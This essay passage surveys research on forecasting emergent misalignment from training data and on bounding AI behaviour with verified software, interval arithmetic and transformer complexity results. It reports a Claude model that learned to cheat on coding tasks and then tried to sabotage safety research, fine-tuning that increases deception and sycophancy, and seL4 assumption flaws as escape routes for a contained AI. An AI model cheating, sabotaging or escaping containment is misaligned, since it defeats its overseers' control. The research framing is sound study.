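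In emergent misalignment, the rules "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the 6,000 training examples, and the model learned a mixture of the two. Evans suggests that pre-training text contains many characters who are bad in general and hardly any who are malicious only when writing Python, which would make the general rule easier to learn. If that is right, researchers should be able to find out which rules training tends to favor and use this to predict what a model will learn.

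### Forecasting 16 kinds of failure

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest test of such forecasts so far. Each of its more than 5,000 questions specifies a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

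Chen and colleagues found the right answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question had four options, one of which was misaligned. Each model answered every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. An increase in misaligned answers counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Ten of the datasets contain a specific flaw, six are harmless, and 16 consist of ordinary training data, most of them with some flawed examples mixed in. The researchers kept only flawed examples that an AI monitor judged a safety reviewer would not flag.

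They built their forecaster using the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with nine datasets it had not seen. This test is demanding because both the models and the data are new, as they would be for a developer who needed a forecast. The test had 426 questions, and the failure became more common in 95 of them, or 22%.

The forecaster combines four signals, all available before the target model is fine-tuned:

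| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | How often this failure mode increased in earlier fine-tuning runs | +0.96 |
| $\gamma$ | How coherently the dataset pushes toward this failure mode | −0.50 |
| $B$ | The dataset's highest $\gamma$ for any failure mode | +2.40 |
| $b$ | How often the target model already picks the misaligned answer | −0.19 |

To get $\gamma$, an AI agent samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second AI model reads the report and some of the examples and gives a score from 0 to 100. The forecaster rescales each signal so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then calculates

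$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.97 + 0.96\alpha - 0.50\gamma + 2.40B - 0.19b.$$

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if $\gamma$ and $B$ are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if $\alpha$ is too. $B$ is the largest of a dataset's $\gamma$ scores, so the two almost always rise together, and the forecasts are just as good without $\gamma$. The negative weight on $\gamma$ therefore does not mean that data promoting deception make a model less deceptive. The large weight on $B$ fits what Betley and colleagues found, since a dataset that pushes hard toward one kind of bad behavior tends to cause several others.

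### How good the forecasts were

Chen and colleagues report three measures of accuracy. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The four-signal forecaster scored 0.801.

Its balanced accuracy was 69.7%. This is the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts on a test set adjusted so that half the answers are "yes". On the original set, always answering "no" would be correct 78% of the time.

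The Brier score was 0.134. Chen and colleagues count the squared error once per forecast, so their scale runs from 0 to 1, unlike the weather forecasters' earlier scale, which ran from 0 to 2. Always forecasting 22% would score about 0.173. Using the four signals reduced that error by a little under a quarter, which shows real but limited skill.

Most frontier models did little better than chance when given only a description of the case and 100 training examples and asked for a probability. The 17 models tested had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Target models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Three frontier models reached 0.72 to 0.76 when they were also given the behavior of weaker models after the same training. With the four signals, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its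 Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of a constant 22% forecast.

Some of the forecaster's success comes from knowing which failures are common. Using $\alpha$ alone gives an AUROC of 0.713, but $\alpha$ is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between them. Among cases with the same failure mode, the full forecaster scores 0.792, compared with 0.700 for a version that never reads the data. Reading the data therefore helps a developer predict which of several datasets is most likely to make a model deceptive.

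The forecaster is much less helpful for predicting which models a given dataset will corrupt. Only $b$ depends on the target model, and its effect is small. Chen and colleagues call the forecaster mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is. In their analysis, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes comes from particular combinations of model and dataset, though some of this is noise. Someone who believes that training is unpredictable could reasonably cite this 40%, but so far researchers have tried only a very crude signal for predicting it.

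Choosing a misaligned answer on a test is also different from behaving badly in a conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a public collection of chats, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. All four gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions than when trained on the full set. For GPT-4.1, however, removing the same number of examples at random reduced misaligned answers more. When an AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1, the researchers could not distinguish the benefit of filtering from zero.

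### Persona vectors

Researchers can also make forecasts from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers find one by prompting a model to show a trait such as "evil", prompting it to suppress the trait, and comparing the activations (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Adding this direction to the activations brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

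To forecast the effect of a training example, they compare the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

$$\text{score} = v \cdot (a_{\text{data}} - a_{\text{own}}),$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and the two $a$'s are the activations for the two answers. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a_{\text{data}} = (2, 1)$ and $a_{\text{own}} = (1, 0)$, the score is $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. A positive score means that training on this example should push the model toward the trait. An evil answer that the model would have given anyway scores about zero, since the model has nothing to learn from it.

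Kowal and colleagues tested this score and three similar methods on datasets in which half the examples were flawed. They removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained the models, which then showed much less of the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples with the persona vector took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for a standard method that estimates how each example changes the weights. Retraining the models made this a proper test of the forecasts, although Kowal and colleagues already knew that the datasets caused misalignment.

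Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset. They averaged a model's activations over the training examples, added this average to the activations while the untrained-on model answered test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. Their examples seemed to have nothing to do with the preferences they caused, so neither a keyword search nor an AI reader found anything suspicious. These are the results for one model with 14 billion weights:

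| Preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are good, but the third misses most of a huge change and the fourth goes in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the one that worked best, which nobody could do before knowing the result. The method finds information in the data that a reader would miss, but it is not yet reliable.

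Nadaf found that the first update of fine-tuning contains information about later ones. In a model with 14 billion weights, the first update's effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, compared across various questions, had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the change up to 375 updates later. But this mostly shows that some questions are easier to shift than others. Training on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material also shifted the preferences, and judges found slightly more misaligned answers after it than after training on ordinary insecure code. The first update was therefore a poor guide to whether the data were harmful.

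### What affects the outcome, and how to measure it

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that the result of fine-tuning does not depend on every detail of the path the weights take. If it did, forecasts from the training data would have little chance of success. They trained one model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size changed during training. Runs that fit the training data equally well ended up similarly aligned. In most of their experiments with other models and data, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The activations that test questions produced before fine-tuning also explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between those questions. The step-size experiment covered only one model and dataset.

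Forecasters also need a reliable way to measure what they are forecasting. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and on scatological data. They classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned, about as many as another team had found after training on deliberately flawed code. Either harmless data can cause misalignment or the usual test measures something else. In both cases, a forecaster that looks for harmful content in the training data could fail to predict the test's results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that the misalignment found after fine-tuning may partly reflect evaluation choices and superficial features of the data, such as answer length.

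A single misalignment rate also leaves out much of how a model's behavior changes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behavior. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it increased discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one behavior. The models' average susceptibility ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), with no clear relation to model size. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

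### Training from scratch and reinforcement learning

The forecasts show that people can learn something about a network's behavior before training and testing it. Chen and colleagues' formula has five constants and doesn't track the weights, yet it predicts better than chance which harmful tendencies will increase. A fine-tuning run may still be computationally irreducible, but that doesn't prevent this kind of forecast. The forecasts give only probabilities, and because they are wrong in about 30% of balanced cases, they can't certify that a dataset is safe.

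These methods also all start from an already trained model. A persona vector comes from activations that acquired meaning during pre-training, and an untrained network's activations are still random. The base rates in Chen and colleagues' formula come from 154 earlier fine-tuning runs on other pre-trained models. None of this helps a developer who has only a new architecture and a large collection of text, which is the case the pessimists' argument is about.

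Forecasts may be possible early in pre-training instead of before it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in the pre-training of a model with 7 billion weights, and that these early vectors can still steer the finished model. Chen and colleagues also suggest forecasting from early versions of a model, which would at least let developers stop a bad run before it finishes. The architecture may matter too. The model that hardly changed in Domingues and colleagues' tests has an unusual design, and they suspect that their fine-tuning method adjusted too little of it to have much effect.

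Predicting the results of reinforcement learning is even harder, because there is no finished dataset to read. The model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks, and its later attempts depend on what it learned from earlier ones. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tasks, even trying to sabotage safety research. A forecaster could have inspected the tasks for opportunities to cheat, but would also have had to predict whether the model would find them. Chen and colleagues did not test their method on reinforcement learning, and it is unclear what their AI agent would read in place of the 1,000 examples.

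## Bounding a class of hazards without exact prediction

A forecast that a dataset has a 12% chance of making a model deceptive can help a developer choose between datasets, but some hazards, such as those of a drug pump, call for a guarantee. Engineers have obtained guarantees for ordinary software for decades, even in programming languages to which Rice's theorem fully applies, by using sound checks. These checks never pass an unsafe program, but they may reject a safe one or answer "unknown".

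### Flight software at Airbus

École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a tool of this kind for C programs. Astrée checks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large for its allotted memory. It flags every such error that could happen, but sometimes raises false alarms.

Astrée uses abstract interpretation. For each point in the program, it computes a set of values that is certain to include every value the variables can have there, without following individual runs. If the set for a divisor excludes zero, no run can divide by zero at that point. If it includes zero, Astrée raises an alarm, which may be false because the set can also contain values that never occur.

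In November 2003, the static analyzer Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took an hour and 20 minutes on a PC, with no false alarms. The proof covers every flight and did not require predicting what the software would do on any of them.

This precision depends on restricting the programs that Astrée analyzes. It excludes programs that request memory while they run or contain functions that call themselves, and its developers added special methods for calculations common in flight control. According to École Normale Supérieure, analyzers for arbitrary C programs typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's operations. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

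Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, explain how Airbus engineers dealt with the alarms on another program, of about 200,000 lines. The first analysis raised 467 alarms, and better settings reduced this to 327. Many came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighboring entries in a table. These entries always differed by more than 1, so the divisor was never zero. But Astrée considered all positions in the table at once, so the two entries had overlapping ranges and their difference could apparently be zero. When the engineers told Astrée to analyze each position separately, only 11 alarms remained. At least one of these was correct, since it concerned a constant too large for the variable that stored it. The engineers eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

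The proof holds only if the engineers describe the program's surroundings correctly, including the range of each sensor. Souyris and Delmas also point out that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. The analysis would pass software that calculates the wrong rudder angle, as long as it never causes a run-time error such as division by zero.

### A kernel that runs untrusted programs

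In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved much more about a much smaller program. The program, also called seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and controls what every other program may do. They proved that its 8,700 lines of C always do what a formal specification requires. A computer checked all 200,000 lines of the proof, which took about 20 person-years, including 11 on work specific to seL4. Verification revealed 144 defects in the code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor.

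The proof matters to the argument about AI mainly because it assumes nothing about the programs running on the kernel, so it holds whatever they do, even if they are malicious. Later proofs show that the kernel prevents programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, announced in August that it had completed the last of these proofs for 64-bit Arm processors.

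No procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever *try* to read another program's memory, but the kernel blocks every unauthorized attempt, just as the pump's last operation limits every dose. Unlike the pump, seL4 is in real use, and Heiser reports in *seL4* (2026) that it runs in mass-produced electric cars. In 2021 the US defense research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that used seL4, and none succeeded.

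seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work as described, and a few hundred lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must not misbehave. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

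Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, even in verified configurations. The flaw was in code that manages the processor's cache, which the proofs assume to be correct. According to *seL4 News*, the next major release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems that release fixed. None of this contradicts the theorems, but an AI system that could find such flaws could use them to escape. Each assumption is therefore a possible escape route when the kernel is used to contain such a system.

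### Interval arithmetic on a small network

A checker can apply Astrée's basic method, computing sets that are certain to be large enough, to a neural network. Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with the range it can lie in. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, and so does $x_1 - x_2$. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. If the hazard is any output above 2, this short calculation proves that none of the network's infinitely many inputs can cause it.

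If the hazard is any output above 1.5, the network is still safe, but interval arithmetic cannot show it. When both ReLUs are active, $y = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. When only one is active, its output is also at most 1, so the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic gives 2 because it adds the maximums of the two ReLUs, even though the first reaches 1 only if $x_2$ is 1 and the second only if $x_2$ is 0. Astrée's false alarms about the table arose in much the same way.

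The remedy is also the same. Splitting the range of $x_2$ in half and analyzing each part separately gives a better bound:

| Range of $x_2$ | Limit on first ReLU | Limit on second ReLU | Limit on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

This proves that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Splitting the range into $n$ equal parts gives a bound of $1 + 1/n$, so 100 parts give 1.01. More computation therefore tightens the bound, but the computation needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input in a network with 100 inputs creates $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$, so verifiers split ranges only where doing so tightens the bound.

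### Bounds that hold for every training run

The interval calculation requires the finished weights, so a guarantee made before training has to cover every network the training run could produce. The pump's final operation provides one such guarantee, and a limit on the size of the weights can provide another.

Take the same architecture with its nine adjustable numbers not yet set:

$$y = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1x_1 + b_1x_2 + c_1) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2x_1 + b_2x_2 + c_2) + d.$$

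Suppose that whenever an update pushes one of these numbers outside the range from −1 to 1, the training software moves it back to the nearest limit. Each ReLU then outputs at most $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, so $y$ is at most $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$. Someone who knows nothing about the data can therefore rule out any output above 7.

The trained network in the example has a maximum output of 1, which is within the limit of 2 from interval arithmetic with its weights and the limit of 7 from the architecture alone. The limit of 7 can't be lowered from the architecture alone, because a network with all nine numbers equal to 1 outputs 7 when both inputs are 1. To get a lower limit before training, a forecaster would need to know something about the data or the training procedure, as Abbe and Sandon do in their theorem about parity.

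Limits on weights also restrict how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Theorists often assume such limits for this reason, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. In the example, changing one input by 0.01 changes each ReLU's output by at most 0.01 and $y$ by at most 0.02, whatever the network has learned.

For deep networks, however, the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and every weight lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a layer can multiply the largest number it receives by up to 100. After ten layers, inputs between −1 and 1 could produce numbers as large as $10^{20}$. Training would probably never produce such a network, but limiting the weights does not rule it out.

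### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some bounds limit which problems a network can solve rather than how large its output can be. A transformer with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation whether its input has ten tokens or a million. It can do more work in each round on a longer input, but it can't add rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*.

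Merrill and Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least a fixed number of its inputs are 1. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that these circuits can solve if their depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays fixed as the input grows and their size grows only polynomially. In the uniform version of the class, a single simple procedure must also generate the circuits for all input lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, in one pass, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in uniform $\mathrm{TC}^0$, provided that the number of bits in its internal values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

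The theorem holds for all weights. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes such results as properties of the function class, "independent of training", so they are predictions from the architecture alone.

Some of the limits these bounds imply depend on unproved conjectures. For example, if uniform $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, a single pass cannot solve every case of a logic problem that requires long chains of rules such as "if A and B, then C". The limit on planning, another problem on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, needs no conjecture. Planning means deciding whether any sequence of permitted actions leads from a given starting point to a goal, and the standard version is PSPACE-complete. Every problem in uniform $\mathrm{TC}^0$ needs only a logarithmic amount of memory, which is provably too little for some PSPACE problems.

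The assumption about precision seems to be a minor weakness, because *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to far greater precision than anyone could use in practice. A more serious weakness is that these limits apply to exact solutions of arbitrarily long problems, so a transformer may still solve difficult problems when the inputs are short, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. The theorem rules out a network that solves *every* planning problem in one pass, but a harmful plan might have only a dozen steps.

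The limit also weakens when a model writes intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, because each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on the number of steps. The model can still solve only problems that need logarithmic memory if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but it can do considerably more if the number grows in proportion to the length.

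The number of tokens a transformer writes still limits which problems it can solve. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $r$ the number of tokens written. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, restate that some transformer can do in about $r$ tokens whatever a Turing machine can do in $r$ steps, and that a Turing machine can do the transformer's work in about $r^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. So if $r$ is proportional to $n$, no training run can produce a transformer that solves a problem requiring $n^3$ Turing machine steps. Le and colleagues also prove that raising the number of tokens from $r$ to any power of $r$ above 1, such as $r^{1.01}$, always makes more problems solvable.

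A proof that no transformer can solve a problem matters more for safety than a proof that some transformer can, because it applies to whatever training finds. A proof that some transformer can solve the problem doesn't show that training will find it, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* points out. An operator can also enforce a limit on the number of tokens without understanding the weights. But few hazards require a model to solve every case of a hard mathematical problem. For example, a model that has memorized instructions for making a poison can repeat them without much computation.

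### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

A person who plays Go against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its next move. Similarly, if people knew that a safe AI system was pursuing a good goal, they might not need to know how it would do so.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, but they deny that knowing a system's goal removes the need for prediction. If the goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, anyone who states it has already predicted the system's behavior. If the system acquired its goal in training, someone has to find out what that goal is. In their example, developers train a robot to find a red square in a maze, but it learns to prefer red floors. Once it has access to paint, it paints the ground red. Programmers could solve this problem by building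 in the goal directly, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no sign that anyone will build general AI this way.

This objection is correct. In the Go example, people expect AlphaGo to win because of its past results, not just because its developers wanted it to. Under the Elo rating system, for instance, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. This forecast requires only the two players' ratings, not knowledge of their moves. Predicting an outcome can therefore be far easier than predicting the actions that lead to it.

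Yet a forecast from past results gives an average, not a guarantee. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go also has an exact definition of winning, and its rules do not change between games. By contrast, if the software that runs the board rejects illegal moves, the program is guaranteed never to place a stone on an occupied point, whatever its goal and however well it plays.

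Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a more ambitious argument against guarantees for highly intelligent systems. If a fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether such a system would act safely, the system could apply the procedure to itself. It would then know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating, which they consider impossible. This argument may rule out a procedure that predicts the system's decision, but a bound doesn't predict the decision. A pump controller that could inspect its own design could verify that the dose will not exceed 10 milliliters, and would still have to calculate how much to give.

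They also accept that the argument does not affect probabilistic predictions. Without thinking about it, a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner. For AI systems, they would allow such predictions only with a provable margin of error. This requirement is sensible when mistakes could be catastrophic, and the forecasts of misalignment from training data do not meet it.

### Undefined harms, loose bounds and agents

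Many hazards have no formal definition, which is the most serious difficulty with bounding them. Suppose a model that monitors a pipeline reports, "The valve is closed." If the valve is open and the model has registered this, the report is a lie, but if the model misread the sensor, it is a mistake. The output is the same in both cases, so no list of forbidden outputs can distinguish them. Deception depends on what the system represents about the world and on what it is trying to make someone believe. It is arguably not a semantic property, in which case Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but a verifier still can't check for it until someone defines it.

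People who verify software know this problem well. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect, and Heiser calls such expectations "inherently informal". Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. Melo and colleagues had the same problem with their judge of acceptable outputs.

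Researchers can still make some progress by proving a narrower property. Confidentiality is also an informal idea, and the seL4 proofs cover a formal version that excludes timing channels. For the pipeline, engineers could require the reported valve state to match the sensor reading, and a checker can test whether it does. This would prevent the model from lying about the valve's state, but not from misleading an operator about why the pressure dropped.

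Even when people can define a hazard, the best available bound may be too loose to help. *INS*, a project description from France's research funding agency, ANR, discusses a successor to Astrée for 1.6 million lines of flight software whose tasks run asynchronously. After four years, the tool could analyze the whole program, but it still raised many alarms. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of a program's specification. A large trained network also lacks the regular structure that Astrée exploits in flight software, so there is less reason to expect that an analysis of one could eliminate false alarms.

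A bound on the network alone may also fail to cover what the network does as part of an agent that acts repeatedly and uses tools. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns that a whole system can remain unpredictable even if every component behaves as proven. For example, a filter that rejects payments above \$100 would allow 500 payments of \$99, for a total of \$49,500.

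The bank can solve the payments problem by limiting the total, without knowing anything about the agent. A newer version of seL4 limits processor time in the same way. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds out of every 10, which leaves 80% of the processor's time for other programs whatever the driver does. Proofcraft completed a correctness proof of this version for RISC-V processors in June 2026.

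Limiting the total works for money and processor time because both pass through a channel somebody controls. An agent that writes to people has effects that no one can add up this way. Its operator can limit it to ten emails a day, but one persuasive email may get a person to do something the agent's own tools would not allow.
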